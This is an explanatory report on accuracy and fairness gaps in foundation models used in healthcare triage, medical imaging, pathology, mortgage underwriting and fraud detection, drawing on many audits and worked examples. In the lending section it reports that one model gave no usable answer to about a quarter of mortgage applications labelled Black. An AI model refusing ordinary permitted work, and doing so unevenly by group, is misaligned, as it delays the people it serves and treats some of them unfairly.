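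Results on eye images are less reassuring. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled 32,633 eye images for *LMOD+* and tested 24 models that accept both images and text, from families including Qwen, InternVL and DeepSeek. The best model was about 58% accurate at screening for disease, and guessing would score 50% if half the eyes were healthy. A model this close to guessing does about equally badly for everyone, so similar scores for men and women would not show that a useful model would perform equally well for both. The models also had to predict patients' age and sex, but this tests whether they can detect these traits, not whether they diagnose one group less accurately.

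A foundation model sometimes loses no more accuracy than rival models when it is moved to a new hospital. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, used emergency records from 689 patients at one hospital in a Korean dataset to predict how urgently 580 patients at another needed care. A large language model that received 40 similar past cases with each new one chose the right level 72% of the time. BioBERT, a much smaller language model trained on the same records, was right 48% of the time. In a Boston dataset, where the training and test patients came from the same hospital, both models were right 68% of the time. But BioBERT was trained on records from 10,000 Boston patients, so its lower accuracy in the Korean data may be due as much to having fewer examples as to the change of hospital.

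### Changing only the patient's background

Researchers can change the patient's stated race or income in a question to a language model and keep the symptoms the same, so any consistent change in the advice must come from that detail. Omar, Soffer and colleagues did this in a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases, each with a different patient background, and gave them to nine language models, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, or about six per model for each version of a case.

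The models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for patients described as having a high income, and more often told low-income patients that they needed no further tests. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. The patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for the number of comparisons.

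This design can detect even a small effect of the patient's description, but it cannot show which recommendation was right. If rich patients get more scans than poor ones, the models may be recommending too few scans for the poor or too many for the rich. A sixfold rise from 1% to 6% also means something different than one from 10% to 60%. And a doctor may have good reason to treat some patients differently, since a homeless patient cannot go home to rest. But the team found no support in clinical guidelines for most of the differences.

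Lee and colleagues ran a similar test using about 190 records of real emergency patients from a Boston hospital, rewriting each with every combination of two sexes and six racial categories. The seven models they tested gave different urgency levels to men and women, and the differences were larger in some racial groups. The paper appeared in June 2026, when its models, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet, were already old. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that biases in three Chinese models varied with the model and the task. Qwen, for instance, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

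Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race, sex and other details. It recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The paper describes the tool as "showing resistance to sociodemographic biases", but the result is inconclusive because the data are compatible with anything from an 8-percentage-point gap in favour of Black patients to a 14-point gap against them.

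In one case, a diabetic emergency, ChatGPT Health made this mistake in four of the eight versions with a Black patient and one of the eight with a white patient. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 28% of the time. The study does not show whether the problem that Omar and colleagues found in other models has been fixed in ChatGPT Health.

### Missed emergencies

The same study also found severe errors that had nothing to do with race. Four of its cases clearly required the emergency department, but in 33 of 64 answers about them (52%), the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The four cases covered only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one version, the tool noted a carbon dioxide level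 that indicated failing breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It made no such errors in 128 answers about textbook emergencies, such as stroke. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in general, but the errors reveal a dangerous weakness with patients who are still getting worse.

Some failures depended on details that should not matter. When a 27-year-old patient told the tool about thoughts of taking an overdose, it showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 answers if the message described only symptoms, but in none of 16 if the message also included normal blood results. The banner appeared in only four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who had.

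The format of the test also affects the error rate. Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and did not allow it to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on one version of each of the 60 cases. With the original format, the models gave the four emergencies too low a priority 17% of the time. ChatGPT Health had made this mistake on one of the same four versions, so it may be no worse than the six general models.

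When a patient described the same four emergencies in ordinary language and the models answered in their own words, the rate rose to 50%. But every answer counted in that 50% recommended same-day care, which the graders had to record as "within 24–48 hours" because the scale had no level in between. On a separately written asthma case, free text had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro never picked the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. Both Claude models got this case right in both formats. A hospital should therefore test a model in the format its patients will use and have doctors judge whether the advice is safe.

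Models missed psychiatric emergencies less often. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models from eight companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 112 invented patients. The models gave too low a priority to 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% interval 1.8% to 15.9%), but still recommended care within 48 hours in all 23.

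The models achieved this partly by overstating the urgency of other cases. Of 786 errors, 97% overstated the urgency, and the models correctly classified only 20% of patients who needed an assessment within a week. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* shows how the mix of cases in a test can raise the score of a model that overstates urgency. Six models averaged 89% accuracy, but half the cases were emergencies, so a model that sent every patient to hospital would have scored 50%. In practice, too many false alarms would overcrowd emergency departments.

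In the psychiatric test, the models' stated confidence was high for 96% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies, so it would not help a clinic decide which cases to pass to a person.

Newer models were not clearly safer. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of four model families, and the share of emergencies recognised changed by between −3.6 and +7.1 percentage points. Each model was tested on only 28 emergencies, so these changes amount to at most two cases. Overall accuracy rose much more in one family, by 25 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

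*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tests more recent versions on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave too low a priority to 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 8, and Grok 4.1 to 11. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of the 30 cases that called for one, Gemini in 8, and the Chinese model Doubao in 4. OpenAI and Google have since released models that none of these tests cover.

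All these triage tests used written cases, not real conversations. The messages in the psychiatric study had a median length of 564 words and contained every relevant fact, which few people in a crisis would manage. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real results are unlikely to be better, because people under-report symptoms and misapply good advice. But a chatbot in real use can ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of free-text answers told the patient to seek more urgent care if a further check or symptom called for it, and a single-message test ends before the patient can report back. Estimating how many emergencies these products miss would require a study that follows real users until they are diagnosed.

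### Explaining the gaps

A gap between groups can have several causes, and each calls for a different remedy. The table gives a test for each.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples | Retrain with more examples from the group | The gap shrinks as examples are added |
| A shortcut | Change only the suspected feature, such as a chest drain or the patient's stated race | The prediction changes although the illness has not |
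| Label errors | Have doctors relabel a sample from each group | The gap shrinks with the corrected labels |
| Harder cases | Match cases by severity, or have doctors read the same ones | The gap shrinks after matching, or the doctors have it too |
| One threshold for groups with different risks | Compare AUC within each group | AUCs are similar, while misses and false alarms differ in opposite directions |

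A shortage of examples, the most common explanation, fits some of the largest gaps poorly. Ilse and colleagues attribute the lower score for non-White patients to their small share of the data, but Fujifilm scanners supplied more images than any other make and had the worst results. In the Boston collection, women account for 48% of the X-rays, and there are almost as many X-rays of people aged 18 to 40 (49,353) as of people over 80 (53,935). Yet among women, the gap between these two age groups is about 20 points.

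The threshold may explain more of the Boston results. Yang and colleagues found that the groups in which the model missed more disease also had fewer false alarms. Suppose 100 young and 100 old patients have the same faint shadow on their X-rays, which indicates disease in 30 of the young patients and 60 of the old ones. A well-calibrated model that can infer age from the image would estimate their risks at 30% and 60%. With a threshold of 50%, it would clear all the young patients, missing 30 who are ill, and flag all the old ones, including 40 who are healthy. The hospital could lower the threshold for young patients, but it would then have to follow up 70 false alarms among them.

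A simple classifier on CheXzero's embeddings identified patients aged 18 to 40 with an AUC of 0.94 and Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists did barely better than chance on race. CheXzero could therefore use these traits as shortcuts in diagnosis, but the result does not prove that it does. Radiologists could also usually tell a patient's sex from the X-ray, yet their miss rates differed less between the sexes than CheXzero's did. Adding the patient's sex, race or age to CheXzero's prompt shrank the gaps between groups for lung opacity but not for pneumonia, so no single mechanism seems to account for all the gaps.

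*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models for shortcuts by changing vital signs and demographic details in 1,001 intensive-care notes. It included vital signs because a model that gave every patient the same prediction would pass a test that changed only demographic details. The study altered one item at a time, for example raising a heart rate from 89 to 120 or changing the patient's ethnicity, and measured how the predicted risk of death changed. A good model's prediction should move in the right direction when the heart rate changes, and any change in response to ethnicity should have a clinical reason. The models differed substantially in how consistently they responded, and ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal these differences.

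Label errors are common in the public X-ray collections. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, cite a report that ruled out pneumonia but was recorded by the labelling software as a case of it. Two radiologists who checked a sample of labels disagreed with many of them. But Yang and colleagues also found gaps in collections that doctors had labelled, so software errors cannot fully explain the gaps. CheXzero could still have learned a bias from the reports it was trained on. If the Boston radiologists overlooked disease more often in young women, the model would learn to do the same.

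The comparison with radiologists is the best evidence on whether CheXzero's gaps between groups arose because some groups had harder cases. The radiologists read the same 666 X-rays and had smaller gaps, which suggests that a trained person could see much of the disease that CheXzero missed. This conclusion is better supported for sex than for race, because the sample probably contains few Black patients.

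Differences between hospitals can be hard to separate from any of these causes. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which of four public collections an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. If one hospital treats more Black patients and uses an older scanner, a gap between hospitals will look like a gap between races. Comparing Black and white patients who had the same scanner at the same hospital would help tell the two apart.

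A hospital that finds a performance gap can start with the easiest checks. It can calculate AUC for each group and scanner from results it already has, and have some of its doctors relabel a few hundred cases. It should do both before asking the developer to collect more data and retrain the model, because more examples would not fix a badly chosen threshold or a mislabelled image file.

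## What studies of lending and payment models have found

A credit score can be less accurate for one group even when the lender applies the same rules to everyone. Scores draw on credit files, which record a person's past loans and repayments. A student or recent immigrant may have a thin file, with a single card or nothing at all, which gives any model less data than the file of someone who has held credit cards and a mortgage for fifteen years.

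### Thin credit files

Suppose half of all applicants are safe, with a 2% chance of default, and half are risky, with an 18% chance. A long credit file lets the lender tell the two apart. With a thin file, the lender guesses right only three times in four, so the applicants who look safe have an average risk of 6% and those who look risky have 14%. A lender that refuses anyone above 5% will approve half of the people with long files and nobody with a thin one, even though both groups are equally likely to repay and the scores would pass a calibration test.

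Thin files harm good borrowers most when the lender is strict. With a looser limit of 15%, the same lender would approve everyone with a thin file, including risky applicants whom it would refuse if it knew more about them.

The main evidence that unequal accuracy across groups matters in lending predates the use of foundation models there. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that widely used US credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups, mainly because these groups' credit files held less information rather than because the scoring models fitted them badly. Using an economic model of the mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would cut the gaps in approval rates by about half. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that many lenders would gain more from better data than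 from adjusting the score.

A more flexible scoring method may make better use of the information in a borrower's file, but it can't recover information the file lacks. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, predicted default on US mortgages with traditional methods and with machine learning, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the use of machine learning. They distinguish two reasons why a flexible model might treat groups differently: it can capture real patterns that a simpler model misses, or it can infer a borrower's race from a combination of other traits.

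Fuster and colleagues also simulated how lenders would use the new predictions. They found that approvals would probably rise in every group, but that average interest rates could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers, a contrast they also describe on VoxEU. A lender that compared only approval rates would miss any such increase and conclude that the new model had helped every group.

### A language model as mortgage underwriter

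A language model can also respond directly to race, even when the other details of an application are the same. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, using 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each, giving the applicant's race as Black or white and the credit score as 640, 715 or 790. They kept income, debts, loan size, property value and state the same. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model when they ran the test in April 2024, to recommend whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

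They repeated the test with less direct signals of race and with instructions meant to prevent bias. The table compares the results for Black applicants, or those with the signal in the first column, with the results for otherwise identical white applicants.

| Signal of race and instruction | Approval rate | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 percentage points lower | 0.35 points higher |
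| Race stated, model told to "use no bias" | No gap detected | 0.14 points higher |
| Race stated, model told to obey fair-lending law | About 2.5 points lower | About 0.25 points higher |
| Typically Black name | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City with the state's largest share of Black residents, against the smallest | No significant gap | 0.06 points higher |

Stating that an applicant was Black lowered the chance of approval as much as taking about 120 points off a white applicant's credit score. The gaps were larger for weaker applications. With a credit score of 654, a Black applicant was 13.3 percentage points less likely to get approval. That applicant would also get a higher interest rate, which would cost about $35,700 over 30 years on an average loan of $334,000.

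The results for names are more relevant to real lending, because a lender would not normally tell the model an applicant's race. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a Philadelphia Fed working paper, found that observable risk explained most of the racial gap in real lenders' refusals. The remaining 1 to 2 points partly reflected risks missing from the data. The 1.3-point gap from names alone is about the same size, which would be a poor result for a system that a lender had bought partly to remove human bias.

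All eight models in the study, including GPT-4 Turbo and models from Anthropic and Meta, recommended higher interest rates when the application identified the applicant as Black. The approval results varied more, partly because Meta's smaller model approved everyone. Claude 3 Opus gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the applications labelled Black, but answered almost all of those labelled white. A lender that measured the gap only among answered applications would miss this difference, even though an unanswered application could delay the customer.

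In slides from January 2026, Bowen and colleagues report a test on 1,000 mortgages for which they knew the borrower's credit score and later repayment. When the model's input included the borrower's race, it set interest rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with similar credit. Without race in the input, the gap was 0.06 points and not statistically significant. Black and white borrowers missed payments at similar rates, which the researchers take as a sign that differences in risk did not justify the higher interest rates.

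The evidence that seeing race raised the rate is strong, but the evidence on repayment is weak. About 10% of white borrowers fell behind on payments. The 95% interval for the difference in that share runs from about 7 percentage points lower for Black borrowers to 9 points higher, and its width suggests only about 50 of the 1,000 borrowers were Black. All 1,000 had already passed a real lender's checks, so the comparison leaves out applicants whom lenders refused.

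### Whether newer models show the same gaps

Later audits have produced conflicting results, even about which groups the models favour. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, most of them from 2025, on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They looked for details that changed a model's decision without appearing in its reasoning. Five models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applications with signs of minority ethnicity 6 percentage points more often, the opposite of what Bowen and colleagues found in older models. A language model wrote the altered applications, so some may have differed in more than the intended trait.

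The same search found effects that a standard audit of race and sex would not test for. Two of Google's Gemma models approved formally written applications 3 to 4 percentage points more often than informal ones, and three models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English. Neither trait shows whether someone can repay a loan, and favouring either could put immigrants at a disadvantage.

Two other audits changed only the applicant's name and found no clear gap. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The model approved 27.27% of those with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names, a difference of two applications. Applications in the same pair so rarely received different decisions that the data rule out a gap as large as GPT-4 Turbo's 1.3 percentage points, at least for this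 model and mix of applications.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring and medical triage as well as lending. The models scored applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The lending test could have missed a ranking penalty smaller than about 0.13 places. It also used only 12 basic credit profiles, so an effect limited to unusual applications might not have appeared. Listing an applicant first improved their position by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect in the rankings. A lender should therefore shuffle applications before asking a model to rank them.

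The largest gaps in refusal rates in recent work come from changing the neighbourhood in an application. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Each model received every application twice, once unchanged and once with the details of a mostly white area of the same city with a similar income level. Averaged over states and racial groups, Llama 3.1 8B refused the original applications 12 percentage points more often than the altered ones. For Hispanic areas in New York, it refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered versions. The average gap was 8.8 points for a version of Llama adapted to finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.6 for Mistral 7B.

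Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the models in which Tripathy and Buckmann found no gap between Black and white names. The two audits' designs may explain the difference. Agarwal and colleagues gave the model the percentage of minority residents as a number, which is harder to overlook than a name. They also couldn't include credit scores, which the public data omit, and they used only applications that real lenders had refused. A model with less financial information may rely more on the neighbourhood. The 12-point gap may therefore be larger than it would be with full applications, but a lender that relied on the name test alone would have been falsely reassured.

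### Whether telling a model to be fair works

The instruction to "use no bias", which is easy to add, removed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap. Similar instructions worked less reliably in the neighbourhood study. An instruction to ignore the area's demographics cut Llama 3.1 8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but an instruction to act as a fair-lending examiner raised it to 14.1. An instruction to comply with anti-discrimination law raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. Agarwal and colleagues note that they did not use the prompt format on which these models were trained, which may have weakened the instructions' effect.

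Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, worry that such instructions hide a bias without removing it. They instead adjusted the model's internal activations to counteract the effect of race, which reduced the gap in loan terms by a third on average and by up to 70%. This requires access to the model's weights, so a lender that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic could not do it. Their results also show why a lender should measure more than one outcome. Among applicants with low credit scores, a small Mistral model offered Black applicants higher interest rates but was also more confident about approving their loans.

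An instruction that works on one model can make another's results worse, so a lender has to test its own combination of model and prompt and retest it when either changes.

### Gaps in reasons and paperwork

A model can approve groups at equal rates and still treat them unequally in other ways. Mistral 7B refused applications at almost the same rate across neighbourhoods, but it gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic area in New York, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the versions in which the area was changed to a mostly white one. Applicants refused for "other" have little to act on, while those refused for "too much debt" can pay some of it off.

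Some of the stated reasons had no basis in the application. The finance version of Llama cited credit history more often for minority areas, although the prompt contained no credit history. Three of the models also cited collateral more often for minority areas, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical. Adding a fairness instruction that mentioned anti-discrimination law raised the number of comparisons in which models gave the vague reason "other" significantly more often for minority areas from 20 to 35 out of 60.

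Language models that only help with documents can also treat groups of people differently. In the tests for *MortarBench*, Columbia DAPLab added deposits from invented people to bank statements and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7% of deposits from people with English names and 74.0% of deposits from people with Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi or Chinese names. An underwriter might then ask applicants with flagged deposits for extra documents, which could delay or prevent a house purchase.

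Much of the effect came from the writing system. GPT-5.5 picked seven in ten names written in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, but none of the same names in Latin letters, which is how a US bank statement would normally print them. Gemini 3.1 Pro still picked seven of ten Chinese names in Latin letters. Keeping only the deposits for which each model rated its confidence highest reduced the average gap from 58 to 33 points, and removed it for GPT-5.5.

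### Models trained on payments and loan tables

Models trained on payment histories might help people with thin credit files. Someone who has never borrowed may still have years of wages, rent and bills passing through a bank account, and a model can learn from these. People who use cash or have just switched banks would benefit less. A lender could test this by measuring the gain in accuracy separately for customers with long, short and empty credit files.

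The gains companies report are averages over all customers, so they don't show how well a model works for particular groups. They also depend heavily on what the company compares its model with. In live use, Ant International's model cut chargebacks by 28% compared with an older model, which is good evidence of an improvement. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* reports that adapting the model to a new business improved results by 34.5% compared with the same type of network trained from scratch. This shows that the earlier training was useful, but it doesn't show whether the model beats the older methods a payment firm might otherwise use.

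Gains vary by task as well. Revolut's model improved fraud detection much more than credit scoring. *CADENCE* points out that the model was only modestly better at predicting whether a subscription payment would recur, and that making it a hundred times larger barely helped. On loan tables, TabPFN-3 did slightly better than the best conventional method. Given 1,000 pairs, each with one borrower who defaults and one who repays, it would rank about 14 more pairs correctly. Overall results could easily improve that much while getting worse for a group that makes up 5% of borrowers.

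None of these gains shows how a model performs in a recession. Ant International's trial lasted only four months, and Revolut, which launched in 2015, has no customer records from the 2008 financial crisis. A model trained in good years may have learned that people with steady wages repay their loans, but in a recession many of those people lose their jobs at once. Payment data might reveal the lost wages sooner than a credit file would, but the lender has already made the loan by then.

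A bank with older records can reasonably test a tabular model by giving it data on loans from before 2008, using it to predict defaults in the following years, and comparing the predictions with actual defaults in each group. Calibration deserves the most attention because TabPFN-3 understated defaults even on ordinary test data.

### Missing outcomes for refused applicants

All these accuracy figures for lending are limited because a lender sees repayment only for the loans it grants. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and a lender approves 900 from group X and 500 from group Y. If 4% of the approved borrowers in each group default, the lender appears from its records to treat the groups equally well, but those records don't show how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

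The data do not include how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. In group Y, 480 approved borrowers repaid and the lender refused 500 people. The false positive rate is 0% if none of those 500 would have repaid and 51% (500 out of 980) if all of them would have. In group X the range is only 0% to 10%, because the lender refused far fewer people. The uncertainty is therefore greatest for the group with the most refusals, and more data on approved loans will not reduce it.

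The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of applicants the model would refuse. If the lender approved 200 of the 500 in group Y and 160 repaid, it could estimate that about 400 of the 500 would have repaid, which puts the false positive rate at about 45%. It would also have to cover 40 defaults, so the method suits small loans better than mortgages. A cheaper option is to check whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid. But people who found another lender were probably safer than those who didn't, so this may overstate how many refused applicants would have repaid.

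The experiments with altered applications avoid this problem because they compare two versions of the same applicant. But they can't show which decisions are right, and neither can the medical tests that changed only a patient's background.

### Inferred race

US mortgage lenders collect applicants' race for monitoring but are not allowed to use it in the decision. For most other consumer loans, lenders are generally barred from asking about race, which helps explain why so much of the research is about mortgages. To test a credit card or car loan model, a lender usually has to infer race from surname and address. The standard method starts with the racial make-up of people with that surname in the census, then updates it using the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood.

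Errors in inferring applicants' groups can make a gap in approval rates look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a lender approves 80% of 4,000 applicants from group X and 60% of 1,000 from group Y. The method wrongly puts 200 members of X in Y and 300 members of Y in X.

| | Approved, group X | Approved, group Y | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Inferred groups, errors at random | 79% | 64% | 14 points |
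| Inferred groups, errors linked to neighbourhood | 81% | 53% | 28 points |

If the errors are random, each inferred group is a mixture of the two real ones, which pulls their approval rates together. But errors are unlikely to be random when the method uses addresses, because it tends to misplace members of Y who live in mostly X areas. In the last row these areas are richer, so the lender approves 80% of the misplaced members of Y, but only 60% of the misplaced members of X, who live in poorer areas. The method therefore replaces some applicants in group Y with others who are approved less often.

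The number of errors is the same in both cases, so knowing the method's error rate is not enough to correct the result. Using each person's probability of belonging to a group, instead of assigning them to one, does not solve the problem if race still affects approval among people with the same surname and neighbourhood. A bank that also offers mortgages can check the method on mortgage applicants, whose race it has on record. This check is useful but imperfect, because mortgage applicants are likely to be richer than the bank's credit card applicants.

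### Wrongful fraud blocks

Fraud systems can also fail particular groups, and wrongly flagging honest customers stops them from using their own money. Ant International and Revolut emphasise how much fraud their models catch and the losses they avoid. These results don't show how often each model flags honest customers in different groups.

A low overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group that bears most of the errors. In an invented example, a firm wrongly blocks about 0.2% of legitimate payments. If recent immigrants make 5% of those payments, the firm could be blocking 2% of theirs and 0.1% of everyone else's. A recent immigrant who makes 200 payments a year would then have four blocked each year on average, while another customer who makes as many would have one blocked every five years. This pattern is plausible because a new account, a foreign address and transfers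 abroad can all look like signs of fraud.

Columbia DAPLab's mortgage tests suggest how this could happen with language models. On questions unrelated to foreign payments, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked out transactions that mentioned informal transfer systems, such as hawala, 23 points more often than those from non-US payment apps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked them out 7 points less often. Low-income migrant workers often use these informal systems to send money home. The test covered only four such systems and a handful of questions, so it justifies a larger test but does not measure the error rate.

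Payment firms can measure their mistakes more easily than lenders can. A firm that blocks a payment doesn't learn whether it was fraudulent, just as a lender that refuses a loan doesn't learn whether it would have been repaid. But the payment firm can let a small random sample of flagged payments through and see which ones customers dispute, which costs far less than approving risky mortgages. It can also ask customers to confirm a payment, although a thief who controls the account may confirm it too. The firm can then compare false positive rates by age, country and length of time as a customer, which it usually has on record.

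## When many institutions rely on the same model

Many hospitals and banks build on the same few base models, so one flaw can affect all of them. A shared model can also make the same mistake about the same person at every institution that uses it, and its supplier can change it for every customer at once. But sharing also lets institutions pool their tests and lets a developer correct a fault once for everyone.

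### Flaws inherited from the base model

The best evidence on inherited flaws comes from pathology, where developers build many cancer tools on a few encoders. Each hospital's images have a recognisable look because laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently. *HERO* (2026), which describes one such encoder, warns that if a base model's embeddings store information about these differences, every application built on the model inherits it.

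de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models on 2,000 small images of tissue from five organs, each with its own type of cancer. The images came from five sources, including hospitals and tissue suppliers. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings identified the source 93% to 99% of the time, but the cancer type only 69% to 83% of the time. Some of the images may not have shown enough to reveal the cancer type, which would explain part of the difference.

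They also proposed a robustness index. For each image, they took the 50 images with the most similar embeddings and counted how many had the same cancer type and how many came from the same source. The index is the first total divided by the second. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, and Phikon-v2 scored lowest, at 0.74. They also tested a classifier that gives each image the label of the images most similar to it. When it used Phikon-v2 and got the cancer type wrong, more than 95% of the closest misleading images came from the same source as the image being classified, compared with 20% expected by chance.

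PathoROB, a larger benchmark published in June 2026, covers 28 types of tissue and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that developed it with the company Aignostics, all 20 models tested had robustness problems, and the hospital an image came from could be identified from their embeddings 88% to 98% of the time. Among similar images, PathoROB's index compares those that share a tissue type but not a hospital with those that share a hospital but not a tissue type. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that only the first kind appear. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites scores from 0.463 to 0.877. Aignostics also uses PathoROB results to promote its own model, Atlas 2, so an independent group should ideally confirm the rankings.

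An embedding that reveals the hospital does not necessarily lead to wrong diagnoses. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested when it does by training classifiers on 15,000 tumour and 15,000 normal lymph-node images from two Dutch hospitals. When each hospital supplied half of each kind, the classifiers were right more than 90% of the time. When one hospital supplied all the tumour images and the other all the normal ones, and the test images had the opposite pattern, accuracy fell below 50%, worse than chance, because the classifiers had learned to recognise the hospital instead of the cancer. Accuracy had already dropped significantly when five in six tumour images came from one hospital and five in six normal images from the other. Adjusting the colours of the images reduced the problem but came far from removing it.

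The reversed test is deliberately extreme, but a milder version could easily arise if a cancer centre supplied most of a developer's tumour images and a general hospital most of the healthy ones. BIFOLD describes a case in which a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant image as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. In the balanced test, however, the classifiers worked even though the base models still recorded the hospital, so an application developer can prevent much of the harm by balancing its own training data.

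Ebbert and Della Corte studied prostate cancer grading, which helps doctors decide whether to treat a tumour or monitor it. Classifiers were 20 to 27 percentage points less accurate on a new slide than on other parts of a slide they had trained on. But they used only nine slides, all from one hospital, and tumours differ between patients, so laboratory differences cannot explain the whole drop. HistoEncoder, the model whose embeddings most clearly revealed which slide an image came from, was also the most accurate on new slides. This is another reason not to treat a hospital or slide signature as a direct measure of diagnostic error.

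Other studies found that results held up well when only the scanner or stain changed. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), researchers scanned the same prostate slides on three scanners. Systems using the base models UNI and Virchow2 gave most slides the same grade each time, with agreement scores of 0.87 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports encouraging results on sarcomas, especially when the training data included a few slides with different stains. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) found in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* that twelve foundation models were consistently more robust than older networks. A hospital that avoided foundation models because of these flaws might therefore end up with a worse system.

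Changing scanners can still cause problems that the usual metrics don't show. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) cites evidence that rescanning slides leaves a model's AUC largely stable but shifts its predicted probabilities. If the hospital keeps its old threshold, the model's sensitivity changes.

### Errors that fall on the same people

Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of sound applicants. If their errors are independent, all three reject 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of these applicants. If the lenders share one model and apply the same threshold, all three reject the same 10%. The table shows the result for 10,000 sound applicants who each apply to every lender.

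| | Separate models with independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Applicants rejected at least once | 2,710 | 1,000 |
| Applicants rejected by all three | 10 | 1,000 |

Each lender's error rate is the same in both columns, so auditing lenders one at a time would not reveal the difference. With separate models, more people are rejected at least once, but nearly all of them can get a loan from another lender, whereas a shared model leaves 1,000 people unable to get a loan from any of the lenders.

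In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) introduced a way to measure this problem, which they call outcome homogenization. They found that decision-makers who shared training data reliably failed more of the same people. Results for a shared foundation model were mixed and depended heavily on how developers adapted it. Two banks with the same base model may therefore make quite different errors if each trains it further on its own customers' data.

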